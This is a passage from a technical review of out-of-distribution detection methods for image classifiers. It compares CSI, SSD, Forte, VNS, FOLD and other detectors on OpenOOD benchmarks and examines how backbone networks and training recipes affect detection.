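On one-class CIFAR-10, CSI's mean AUROC is 94.3% and SSD's is 90.0%. Rotated negatives explain only part of that gap, because CSI's default score also averages over 40 altered copies of each test image, whereas SSD needs only one pass through the network. When Tack and colleagues scored a single copy with just similarity and length, the same CSI network reached 91.3%, close to SSD's 90.0%. Their plain SimCLR network reached 87.9%, below SSD, so SSD's Gaussian distance seems to be at least as good a score as similarity times length when the training is similar.

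SSD scores 90.6% and CSI 89.2% when all ten CIFAR-10 classes are ID and CIFAR-100 is OOD. These figures come from separate papers whose networks and training may differ, so a gap this small doesn't establish which method is better.

The difference in computation is clearer. CSI trains for 1,000 passes over the data, and each pass includes two copies of every image in each of four rotations. For one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images, the network processes 40 million images, four times as many as in plain contrastive training of the same length. SSD doesn't use the rotations. At test time, CSI processes 40 copies of each image, which takes about 40 times as much computation as processing one. Using only four copies lowered its AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 from 94.1% to 92.2%.

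CSI also has to store training features, but this storage can be greatly reduced. Tack and colleagues replaced the features with 1% as many cluster centres, and the AUROC fell by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on ImageNet-30.

### What do labels add to SSD?

SSD+ is a version of SSD for labelled data. It replaces the self-supervised loss with the supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of images with the same label. Each class then forms its own cluster, and the detector can measure the distance from a new image to the nearest cluster.

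Sehwag and colleagues obtained the best-known SSD+ result on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, an AUROC of 78.3%, with a softmax score rather than a feature distance. With the Mahalanobis distance, SSD+ reached 72.1% according to the paper's text, but 71.0% according to one of its tables. An ordinary classifier with a softmax score had already reached 78.0%, so contrastive training raised the best result on this pair by only 0.3 points. Labels improved the distance-based detector by only 2.5 or 1.4 points over SSD's 69.6%, depending on which figure is right.

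On CIFAR-10, the distance-based version, SSD+, is more convincing. Sun and colleagues compared it with the labelled version of CSI on five OOD sets and found an average FPR95 of 16.5% for SSD+ and 24.2% for CSI. CSI did much better on iSUN (10.4% against 33.6% for SSD+) but much worse on house numbers (37.4% against 1.5%). In the same study, nearest neighbours did better than SSD+ on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

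### BootOOD creates its own outliers

In *BootOOD*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) extend the use of both artificial outliers and feature length. They call their method fully self-supervised. It uses no real OOD data, but it does train a classifier with class labels. The method makes artificial outliers by mixing the features of two images from different classes, then trains the network to give these mixtures shorter features than real images.

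The reason for mixing comes from neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in the training of a classifier. The features of each class gather tightly around their mean. Measured from the centre of all the data, the class means have about the same length m and point as far away from one another as possible. The cosine between any two of C class means is then −1/(C − 1), and a mixture with shares λ and 1 − λ has the squared length

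m² × [1 − 2λ(1 − λ)(1 + 1/(C − 1))].

With ten classes and equal shares, the mixture has a length of 0.67m. Mixtures therefore start out closer to the centre than real images, and training widens the gap. An extra part of the network sorts the mixtures into several target lengths during training, and the user removes it afterwards.

On near-OOD tests for CIFAR-10, feature length then gave an AUROC of 92.4%, compared with 90.7% for nearest neighbours on an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100 it gave 43.1%, which is worse than guessing, even though the paper describes ID features there as clearly longer than OOD features. The paper's reported result of 83.1% for CIFAR-100 uses the entropy of the class probabilities instead, and its result for ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) uses MSP.

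The paper states that a validation set of ID images determined which score to use for each dataset, but ID images alone seem unlikely to reveal which score detects outliers best. Training on length appears to help, since removing it lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 by about 4%, but it doesn't make length a reliable score.

### Forte compares whole batches of images

Forte gives up training altogether. Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024), in *Forte*, use three large pretrained networks as they are: CLIP, DINOv2 and ViT-MSN. The detector needs no class labels for the user's data, although CLIP did learn from captions. For each network, it computes four numbers that describe how a test image lies relative to a set of normal reference images:

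- Precision is 1 if the test image lies closer to some reference image than that image's own k-th nearest reference neighbour does, and 0 otherwise.
- Density measures how many reference images satisfy this condition.
- Recall is the share of reference images that lie closer to the test image than its k-th nearest neighbour in the test batch.
- Coverage is 1 if at least one reference image lies that close, and 0 otherwise.

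Forte computes these numbers for another set of normal images and fits a density model, such as a mixture of Gaussians, to the numbers. It treats a test image as suspicious if its combination of numbers is unlikely under that model.

With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the Gaussian-mixture version of Forte reached an AUROC of 97.6%, seven points above SSD. With ImageNet as ID, it reached 98.3% on NINCO and 95.0% on SSB-hard, another near-OOD set. A detector that used the logits of a classifier trained with labels on top of DINOv2 reached 88.4% and 77.3% on the same sets, so a strong backbone alone does not explain Forte's lead.

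Another possible explanation is that recall and coverage depend on the other images in the test batch. Suppose each image has a single feature value, k is 1, the reference images lie at 0, 1 and 2, and the test images lie at 1.4, 8 and 8.5. The image at 8 is 0.5 from its nearest test neighbour and 6 from the nearest reference image, so its coverage is 0, as expected for an outlier. If the image at 8.5 were removed, the nearest test neighbour of the image at 8 would be 6.6 away and its coverage would be 1. An outlier can therefore look more normal when the batch contains no similar outliers.

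Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that, because of these two numbers, Forte compares two samples. They argue that real inputs are also a mixture of ID and OOD data. However, a benchmark that supplies thousands of similar outliers at once is a favourable case for Forte. The other detectors in the comparison score each image separately.

Using several networks helped most on a harder task, where ten kinds of ImageNet vehicle were ID and other vehicles, such as fire engines and pickups, were near-OOD. (Minivans appear in both of the paper's lists.) CLIP alone had an AUROC of 88.8%, CLIP with DINOv2 had 91.4%, and all three networks had 91.2%.

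Forte also flags many images that are ID under the label rule. It separated ordinary ImageNet photographs from drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes with an AUROC of 93.6%, nearly as high as for SSB-hard. For ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage, the AUROC was 82.3%. Ganguly and colleagues count these detections as a success. But for a user who wants the classifier to keep working on drawings, flagged drawings would be false alarms, and a detector that has never seen the class labels has no way to learn that a drawing of a dog belongs to the same class as a photograph of one.

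## Which method wins on the standard benchmarks?

No detector wins on all the standard benchmarks. Feature-based detectors usually beat MSP on far-OOD images, but when the classifier has 100 or more classes, most of them do no better than MSP on near-OOD images. The best evidence comes from OpenOOD v1.5, in which Zhang and colleagues ran nearly 40 methods under the same conditions. They also surveyed the test settings of more than 100 recent papers and found little consistency in the choice of datasets, so results from different papers are hard to compare.

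### How OpenOOD v1.5 compares detectors

The benchmark has four ID datasets, each with its own near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, Places | ResNet-18 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, Places | ResNet-18 |
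| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | ResNet-18 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | ResNet-50 |

Zhang and colleagues trained each ResNet-18 three times and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K they used one publicly available ResNet-50, so those results don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

The near-OOD sets for ImageNet are harder partly because of how they were built. The OOD sets for CIFAR are grouped by content, and the near group isn't always harder. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, MSP has an AUROC of 80.3% on near-OOD images and 77.8% on far-OOD images.

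Many detectors have settings to tune, such as k in the nearest-neighbour method. Lee and colleagues, among others, earlier chose these settings using test images, which makes results look better than they would be in practice. OpenOOD v1.5 sets aside separate ID and OOD images for tuning, and the OOD ones come from classes that don't appear in the OOD test sets. These OOD tuning images are 1,000 pictures from TinyImageNet for CIFAR and 1,763 from OpenImage-O for ImageNet. This is a clear improvement, but the tuning images still come from the same collections as some of the test images, an advantage that a user who doesn't know what outliers to expect won't have.

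### Feature distances help most on far-OOD images

On ImageNet, the main rivals to the feature-based detectors are activation-shaping methods, which change an input's features before computing the energy score. ReAct caps unusually high values. ASH, which needs no training data, sets most of the values to zero and enlarges the rest, so it might turn (6, 2, 1, 1) into (7.5, 2.5, 0, 0).

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' AUROC results for the main detectors. CIDER trains the network with a contrastive loss and then compares inputs with stored training features.

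| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 80.6% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 80.2% | 82.9% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
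| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 75.0% | 81.7% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| CIDER | 90.7% | 94.7% | 73.1% | 80.5% | 69.0% | 92.2% |

(The CIFAR-100 near-OOD values for ASH and nearest neighbours are averages of the results that Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, got on the same networks.)

On far-OOD images, the relative Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and ViM all beat MSP on all three datasets. ViM's lead over MSP grows from 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 to 7.5 on ImageNet-1K. On near-OOD images, all three methods beat MSP only on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours and the relative distance match MSP, and ViM is 5 points worse. On ImageNet-1K, only the relative distance beats MSP, by 1 point, while ViM is 4 points behind MSP and nearest neighbours are 5 behind.

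The advantage of nearest neighbours depends on the test set. In Pasarkar and Dieng's results for the CIFAR-100 networks, nearest neighbours are about 6 points ahead of MSP on handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. The two are level on Places, and nearest neighbours are 1.5 points behind with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. Digits and textures look quite unlike the training photographs, so their features probably lie far from the stored ones. An unfamiliar animal or vehicle shares fur or wheels with the known classes, so its feature may lie close to the training data. The logits are then a better clue, because they measure how well the image fits each known class.

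The ranking also changes with the dataset. Of the seven post-hoc detectors in the table, nearest neighbours come first on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 and sixth for ImageNet-1K, while ASH goes from last to first. The relative Mahalanobis distance comes second on both datasets. Part of the reason may be the number of classes, since a thousand classes leave less empty space between them for outliers. ImageNet-200 has the same OOD sets as ImageNet-1K but a fifth of the classes, and nearest neighbours trail MSP there by only 1.8 points on near-OOD images. But the network also differs, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

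The plain Mahalanobis distance does badly here, with a near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K only slightly better than guessing. The version that combines several layers, which is responsible for much of the method's early reputation, is worse than the plain one on both OOD groups for all four ID datasets. Subtracting the background distance helps far more than Ren and colleagues reported. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, it raises the AUROC by 22 points, from 55.9% to 77.8%, compared with 6 points in their experiments.

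Contrastive training doesn't consistently improve near-OOD detection. CIDER has the highest near-OOD score in the table on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K it does worse than nearest neighbours applied to an ordinarily trained network. Sun and colleagues found large gains from contrastive training on ImageNet, but they did not test on SSB-hard or NINCO.

CSI reached 89.5% on near-OOD and 92.0% on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, slightly below nearest neighbours on both. On the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-100 it got only 66.3%. Its network classified 61.6% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 77.3% for the ordinary network, so the training may have worked badly on that dataset. Zhang and colleagues didn't have the computing power to run CSI on ImageNet.

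### Does any method win everywhere?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method consistently outperforms the others, and their results support this. With near-OOD and far-OOD images on four ID datasets, there are eight comparisons. Six different methods come first among the 20 post-hoc ones:

- Nearest neighbours and ViM win on CIFAR-10, on near-OOD and far-OOD images respectively.
- On CIFAR-100, the largest logit wins on near-OOD images and the relative Mahalanobis distance on far-OOD ones.
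- Temperature scaling wins on near-OOD images for ImageNet-200.
- ASH wins the other three comparisons, all on ImageNet.

Some of these wins mean little. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, the top seven methods are within a point of one another.

Temperature scaling is the only method that always beats MSP, and it differs only slightly from it. It divides all the logits by a constant before applying softmax, then uses the top probability as MSP does. Its gains range from less than 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 to 2.3 points on far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. On near-OOD images for ImageNet-200, it is the only post-hoc method that beats MSP.

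Zhang and colleagues partly blame the lack of a winner on inconsistent evaluation in earlier work. This inconsistency might have led researchers to design methods that suit particular datasets, but it can't explain why the ranking changes within a single benchmark that evaluates every method the same way.

The overall ranking also depends on how one averages the scores. ImageNet-1K has three far-OOD sets and two near-OOD sets, so a plain average gives more weight to far-OOD detection. By that average, nearest neighbours beat MSP by 82.5% to 81.5%. If the two groups count equally, both methods score 80.6%.

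The ranking also depends on the measure. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026; not the NNGuide team) averaged Zhang and colleagues' results over all four ID datasets. Among the older methods, ReAct and nearest neighbours have the highest AUROC, at 86.3% and 86.2%, but ViM has the lowest FPR95, at 42.4%. Nearest neighbours follow at 43.2% and the relative Mahalanobis distance at 43.8%, while ReAct is well behind at 47.7%.

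Changing the training can make more difference than changing the detector. AugMix, which blends several altered versions of a training image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 78.2% to 82.2%, the highest in Zhang and colleagues' results, although it wasn't designed for OOD detection. Training with examples of outliers also helped a lot in some cases. Outlier exposure reached 88.3% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, but its training outliers resembled TinyImageNet, one of the two test sets. On far-OOD images it reached 81.4%, slightly below nearest neighbours, which use no outliers.

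### What have newer detectors changed?

Pasarkar and Dieng tested new detectors on the OpenOOD networks, as did Park and colleagues. Both teams were promoting their own methods and chose which rivals to include. Their baseline results add little independent evidence about the older methods, because Park and colleagues copied most of theirs from Zhang and colleagues, while Pasarkar and Dieng reran theirs on the same saved networks and mostly got the same numbers. These results don't show whether the ranking would hold on newly trained networks.

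Pasarkar and Dieng's detector, the Vendi Novelty Score (VNS), is based on the Vendi score, a measure of diversity. The Vendi score is 1 for a set of identical features and N for a set of N features that are all at right angles to one another. VNS measures how much the diversity of a class's training features would increase if the new input's features were added.

To make this fast, the detector keeps only the main direction of each class's normalised features and the corresponding eigenvalue λ, which is close to 1 if the features all point nearly the same way. For a class with many images, the increase in the logarithm of the score, multiplied by the class size, is then approximately

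2 − 2 cos²θ / λ,

where θ is the angle between the input's feature and the main direction. If λ is 0.8, an input with a cosine of 0.9 gets −0.03 and one with a cosine of 0.5 gets 1.4. In practice, then, VNS measures the angle between an input and each class. It adds up the results for the most probable classes, giving more weight to those with higher probabilities, and can subtract a similar term for the whole training set. Like ViM and NNGuide, it combines features with class scores.

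**FOLD.** Park and colleagues' detector uses the curvature of the energy score, which measures how quickly its slope changes as the feature moves. With pᵢ for the class probabilities and wᵢ for the weight vector of class i, this works out as

curvature = Σ pᵢ‖wᵢ‖² − ‖Σ pᵢwᵢ‖².

The curvature is the variance of the class weight vectors, averaged using the class probabilities. Suppose two classes have weight vectors of length 1 at right angles. The curvature is 0.5 if the classifier splits its probability evenly between them, and 0.02 if it gives one of them 99%. If the two vectors were identical, the curvature would be 0 in both cases, so a split between similar classes counts as weaker evidence of an out-of-distribution input than a split between very different ones.

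FOLD uses geometry but stores no training features, so it is closer to MSP than to a distance-based detector. It also partially normalises each feature by dividing it by its length raised to a power α between 0 and 1. The best α was close to 1 on CIFAR-10 but about 0.2 on ImageNet.

The table compares AUROC for each ID dataset, averaged over all the OOD sets. The ImageNet results use the ResNet-50. AdaSCALE is a recent activation-shaping method that enlarges the feature values by an amount it adjusts for each image.

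| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.8% | 78.6% | 81.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 92.2% | 81.7% | 82.5% |
| ViM | 91.9% | 79.5% | 84.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 91.4% | 82.0% | 82.6% |
| Relative, with normalised features | 91.4% | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| FOLD | 92.5% | 81.9% | 85.7% |
| FOLD with ReAct | 92.3% | 82.2% | 88.0% |
| VNS | 93.1% | 82.3% | 89.3% |
| ASH | 77.4% | 79.8% | 88.7% |
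| AdaSCALE | 86.6% | 81.6% | 92.1% |

VNS does better than all the older feature-based detectors on all three datasets. It also beats MSP on near-OOD images by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K and by 1 point on CIFAR-100. Much of this advantage depends on weighting by class probabilities. Without that weighting, VNS's average on the ResNet-50 falls from 89.3% to 85.0%, about the same as the relative Mahalanobis distance with normalised features.

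Normalisation slightly changes the ranking of the older feature-based detectors. On ImageNet-1K, the relative Mahalanobis distance moves from behind ViM to just ahead of it. On CIFAR-100, it moves from just ahead of nearest neighbours to level with them. Nearly all of its improvement on ImageNet-1K is on far-OOD images, where its AUROC rises from 86.4% to 90.4%. On near-OOD images, its AUROC rises by only 0.6 points.

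There is still no overall winner. AdaSCALE leads clearly on ImageNet-1K but does worse than MSP on CIFAR-10. FOLD reports the best average among the methods it compares, but it doesn't include AdaSCALE or VNS.

VNS is also fast. Pasarkar and Dieng measured 0.8 milliseconds per image on the ResNet-50, compared with 65 milliseconds for the relative Mahalanobis distance with normalised features. Transforming the class means in advance would probably close most of that gap.

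### How much depends on tuning and feature length?

FOLD's lead depends on having OOD images for tuning. Its AUROC averages 87.2% over the four ID datasets when α is tuned on such images. Park and colleagues also offer a version that chooses α from ID images alone, by hiding the logit of the correct class to imitate an unknown object. That version averages 86.2%, the same as nearest neighbours, which did use OOD images for tuning.

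Nearest neighbours may also be sensitive to tuning. Pasarkar and Dieng tuned the detectors on random noise instead of real OOD images. Their near-OOD result for nearest neighbours on the ResNet-50 is 65.9%, compared with 71.1% in OpenOOD v1.5. Noise is so easy to detect that it may give little guidance on which k works for realistic outliers. However, their paper lists identical nearest-neighbour results for a vision transformer. One of the two sets must be a copying error, so the 65.9% may not belong to the ResNet-50.

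Park and colleagues also tried normalising the features before applying the older class-score detectors. On CIFAR-10, full normalisation raised MSP's AUROC from 89.8% to 92.0% and lowered its FPR95 from 37.2% to 27.8%. The nearest-neighbour method, which always uses normalised features, achieves 92.2% and 27.5%. Most of its advantage over MSP on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from ignoring feature length rather than from using distances.

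Full normalisation can hurt other scores. On ImageNet-200 it hardly changed the AUROC of MSP but cut that of energy from 87.5% to 64.9%. A likely reason is that shorter features give smaller logits, and energy sums the exponentials of all 200 logits. If one logit is 1 and the other 199 are 0, the energy is −5.31, compared with −5.30 if all 200 are 0, so small variations in the other logits can easily hide the evidence for the top class. MSP still separates the two cases well, with top probabilities of 1.3% and 0.5%.

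## How much does the result depend on the network behind the features?

Changing the network can move a detector's AUROC by more than 10 points, about as much as changing the detector does. Wang and colleagues ran nine detectors on each of six ImageNet networks. The table gives each network's accuracy and the AUROC of four detectors, averaged over textures, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O. The first two networks and DeiT are vision transformers, and the other three are convolutional.

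| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 85.4% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Swin | ImageNet-21K | 85.3% | 87.6% | 87.8% | 92.2% | 94.1% |
| BiT | None | 81.3% | 77.3% | 78.5% | 86.6% | 90.9% |
| ResNet-50d | None | 80.5% | 78.0% | 71.1% | 88.3% | 89.2% |
| RepVGG | None | 80.5% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 86.1% | 87.8% |
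| DeiT | None | 82.0% | 79.5% | 72.8% | 85.0% | 85.3% |

Plain MSP on the ViT does slightly better than ViM on ResNet-50d, and clearly better than ViM on RepVGG and DeiT. Users who can choose the network may therefore gain more from choosing a better one than from using a more elaborate detector.

ViM has the highest AUROC on every network, but its lead over the Mahalanobis distance falls from 4.3 points on BiT to 0.2 on both the ViT and DeiT. On the ViT, both scores are so high that there is little left to gain. On DeiT, the lead is probably small because the energy score, which ViM adds to the residual, is weak. The residual alone reaches an AUROC of 84.2%. By FPR95, both ViM (70.0%) and the Mahalanobis distance (73.2%) do worse on DeiT than MSP (66.4%).

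Activation shaping is even more sensitive to the network. Adding ReAct raised the energy score's AUROC from 71.1% to 82.9% on ResNet-50d but lowered it from 76.4% to 49.1% on RepVGG, which is no better than guessing.

### Architecture or pretraining?

The two best networks are both transformers, but they are also the only two pretrained on ImageNet-21K. DeiT has nearly the same architecture as the ViT but was trained only on ImageNet-1K, and ViM does worse on it than on any of the convolutional networks. This suggests that the larger pretraining set, rather than the transformer architecture, explains the better results, as Wang and colleagues also conclude.

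The ViT was not better on every test set. On textures, ViM scored 98.9% with BiT but 95.3% with the ViT. The Mahalanobis distance also did worse with the ViT, but MSP and energy did better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ViT responds strongly to small patches of an image. The detector might then accept a surface made of familiar-looking patches as in-distribution, even if the image shows no known object.

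*In or Out?* tested 26 networks on NINCO and found two separate benefits of pretraining. First, pretrained networks are usually more accurate, which helps MSP, whose FPR95 fell roughly linearly as accuracy rose. Second, pretraining seems to improve the features themselves. When each network used its best detector, which was almost always feature-based, the networks trained only on ImageNet-1K all did about equally well, whatever their accuracy, while most of those pretrained on ImageNet-21K did better. A pretrained BiT with an accuracy of only 82% outperformed every network without pretraining.

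More pretraining data did not always improve detection. An EfficientNet trained on JFT-300M (about 300 million images) and several transformers that started from CLIP were among the most accurate networks in the comparison, but their detection was surprisingly poor. With the relative Mahalanobis distance, a ViT-B trained on ImageNet-21K with standard supervised classification clearly beat both the CLIP-based versions and one trained with the DeiT3 recipe.

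That ViT-B was trained with the augreg recipe. Müller and Hein later found that features from augreg networks were close to Gaussian, while those from DeiT3 had many extreme values. This may explain much of the difference for Gaussian detectors. Near-Gaussian features would not mean the network works well with every feature-based score, though, and nearest neighbours did much worse than MSP on it.

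Results on simple synthetic images also varied with the network. On a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every plain black, white and grey image as in-distribution, with or without ImageNet-21K pretraining. On the pretrained ViT it accepted none of them, but ViM accepted all the white ones on the same ViT.

### One architecture, 56 training recipes

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet-1K but with different recipes. The recipes include 22 kinds of data augmentation, 15 versions of adversarial training (which trains on images altered to fool the network), seven contrastive or self-supervised methods, and ten modern recipes that combine several techniques for higher accuracy. None of the recipes was designed for OOD detection.

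The eight OOD sets were the five that OpenOOD v1.5 uses for ImageNet, two sets of small greyscale images (handwritten digits and clothing), and the synthetic images released with NINCO. Krumpl and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each network, following the OpenOOD procedure and using separate ID and OOD images. For nearest neighbours they tried five values of k between 50 and 1,000. The default settings suit ordinary training, so using them throughout might have put the other training recipes at a disadvantage. The Mahalanobis distance, its relative version, ViM and NNGuide had no settings to tune in this study.

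The table gives nine of the networks in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, with the AUROC averaged over all detectors and OOD sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.6% | 70.6% |
| Stylised images only | 60.2% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 89.1% |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
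| timm A2 (modern recipe) | 79.9% | 86.7% |
| TorchVision 2 (modern recipe) | 80.9% | 74.3% |

Earlier studies had often found that more accurate classifiers also detect outliers better. Here that held only for networks up to the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50, with a rank correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and AUROC. Above that accuracy, the correlation was −0.08. This probably understates the decline, because it seems to pool results from individual detectors and test sets, which differ greatly for other reasons. Across the 27 networks at least as accurate as the ordinary ResNet-50, the rank correlation between accuracy and mean AUROC is about −0.6. All nine networks above 79% accuracy have a lower mean AUROC than the ordinary one.

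Accuracy itself is unlikely to cause the better detection. Most of the less accurate networks were adversarially trained at different strengths, so the rise in detection with accuracy largely shows that stronger adversarial training makes both worse. The network trained only on stylised images, repainted so that texture no longer reveals the class, detects outliers better than three more accurate, adversarially trained networks. Among the more accurate networks, MixUp and AugMix have nearly the same accuracy, but their mean AUROCs differ by almost 6 points.

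Faulty test images could also produce a decline. *In or Out?* points out that some supposed OOD images contain objects from ImageNet classes, and a more accurate network is more likely to recognise them and be penalised for it. But Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and fall on digits, clothing and synthetic images, so faulty images can't be the whole explanation.

### Which detectors depend most on the recipe?

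Krumpl and colleagues measured how much of the variation in AUROC came from each source. The kind of OOD data accounted for 34%, the network alone for 10%, the detector alone for 7%, and particular combinations of network and detector for another 21%. If a new training recipe lowered every detector's AUROC by 5 points, the drop would count towards the network alone. The 21% covers cases such as one detector losing 30 points on a network where another hardly changes. Excluding the near-OOD sets, on which all the detectors struggle, raised this share to about a third.

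SCALE, an activation-shaping method similar to ASH, had the best average rank over the 56 networks, but its results varied widely between them. SCALE, ASH and ReAct all did best, or nearly so, on the ordinary ResNet-50, which researchers usually use to develop and test such methods. GRAM, which uses statistics of the features at many layers, ranked second and varied much less. Its average AUROC was only 1.7 points lower than its AUROC on the ordinary ResNet-50.

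Among the methods that use feature geometry, Krumpl and colleagues recommend nearest neighbours and the relative Mahalanobis distance as relatively stable for a network trained with an unusual recipe. They do not include the plain Mahalanobis distance or ViM in their examples of stable detectors. Müller and Hein's results also suggest that the plain Mahalanobis distance is sensitive to the network, since its FPR95 varied widely across four versions of the same transformer. Normalising the features reduced that variation.

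A small test on four ViT-B/16 networks trained only on ImageNet-1K gave similar results. Nearest neighbours, the relative distance and GRAM performed fairly well, while activation shaping did much worse than on ResNets. However, a detector that is stable across networks may still not be the best choice for a particular one. Nearest neighbours, for example, did poorly on the augreg transformer.

### Mistakes on known classes

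One reason the responses differ is that detectors treat misclassified ID images differently. Krumpl and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for correctly classified and misclassified ID images.

| Detector | Correct ID images against OOD | Misclassified ID images against OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The overall AUROC is the average of the two columns, weighted by the shares of correct and misclassified images. At 76% accuracy, MSP's overall AUROC is 0.76 × 90.7 + 0.24 × 67.7 = 85.2%. If accuracy fell to 56% and nothing else changed, MSP's AUROC would fall to 80.6%. The same change would lower the nearest-neighbour AUROC only from 87.9% to 86.9%. This fits the finding that MSP improves steeply with accuracy in the lower range, while nearest neighbours improve only modestly.

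### Why MixUp and CutMix hurt detection

The decline at higher accuracy needs another explanation, and the training labels are a likely one. MixUp blends two images and their labels, so a blend of 70% dog and 30% cat is labelled with those percentages. The loss is lowest when the "dog" logit exceeds the "cat" logit by log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and a larger gap increases the loss. With an ordinary label of 100% dog, a larger gap always lowers the loss. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and splits the label in proportion to area, which has the same effect. Both methods so discourage the large logits that usually distinguish known images from unknown ones.

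Krumpl and colleagues compared four of the ResNet-50s on iNaturalist. The TorchVision 2 recipe combines MixUp and CutMix with stronger augmentation and label smoothing, which gives every wrong class a small share of the label. The table shows FPR95 for the largest logit and for ReAct.

| Training | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
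| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

Under the newer training recipes, ReAct goes from much better than the largest-logit score to worse. ReAct caps very high feature values. In ordinarily trained networks, OOD images occasionally produce such values and activate the features less regularly than ID images, which activate them fairly evenly. This pattern gradually changes under the newer recipes, so capping no longer removes the right part of the feature.

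The recipes also compress the features. One measure of this is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the features really use. With λ₁, …, λ_D for the variances along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, it is

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

The participation ratio falls as variance concentrates in fewer directions, from 4 for four equal variances to 1.1 for variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1. MixUp lowered this ratio, the total variance and the average feature length, and CutMix lowered the variance and length slightly more. With TorchVision 2, variance and length collapsed, and the share of feature values close to zero grew more than a hundredfold.

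Shrinking every feature vector by the same factor does not affect distance-based detectors. If training halved every vector, the normalised features would stay the same, and so would the Mahalanobis distance, because the standard deviation in each direction would also halve. Losing directions is more harmful, because an outlier then has fewer ways to differ from the training data. The plain Mahalanobis distance also works less well when feature lengths vary too much between images, as Müller and Hein found for SwinV2.

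### Class clusters and augmentation

Tighter class clusters may be why contrastive training improved the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues. Yet in the table, the supervised contrastive network's mean AUROC is 10 points below the ordinary network's. That mean covers 21 detectors, many of which may be unsuited to the contrastive network's features. Müller and Hein found such a mismatch between their own supervised contrastive network and the Mahalanobis distance without normalisation. The low mean is therefore weak evidence that tight clusters don't help detection.

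Augmentation might hurt by training the network to ignore a property that distinguishes outliers. For example, if a network learns to give red and blue flowers the same features, those features can't be used to detect an unfamiliar flower by its colour. The evidence is mixed. A network trained to rely on shape had a mean AUROC of 88.3%, compared with 89.0% for one trained to rely on texture, so reducing the use of texture had little effect on average. But the average could easily hide a loss on one kind of outlier.

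The self-supervised networks, whose training depends heavily on augmentation, all did worse than the ordinary one. Their mean AUROCs were between 84.1% and 88.0%, even though each had a classifier on top that was trained with labels. Training one of them, MoCo v3, for 1,000 passes over the data instead of 100 raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 74.6% and its AUROC from 84.1% to 85.6%. These averages don't support the idea that training without labels preserves more information for detection.

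### Large pretrained backbones

CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on far larger collections than ImageNet-1K, and a user can apply a nearest-neighbour or Gaussian score to these models' features without training a new backbone. Forte has the strongest results so far, although part of its lead may come from scoring whole batches of images.

The simpler detector in the same comparison, which used the logits of a classifier on top of DINOv2, averaged 82.9% over NINCO and SSB-hard, while MSP on OpenOOD's ResNet-50 averages 76.0%. Better features seem to help with near-OOD images even when the score is basic, but the detector still makes many mistakes at 82.9%.

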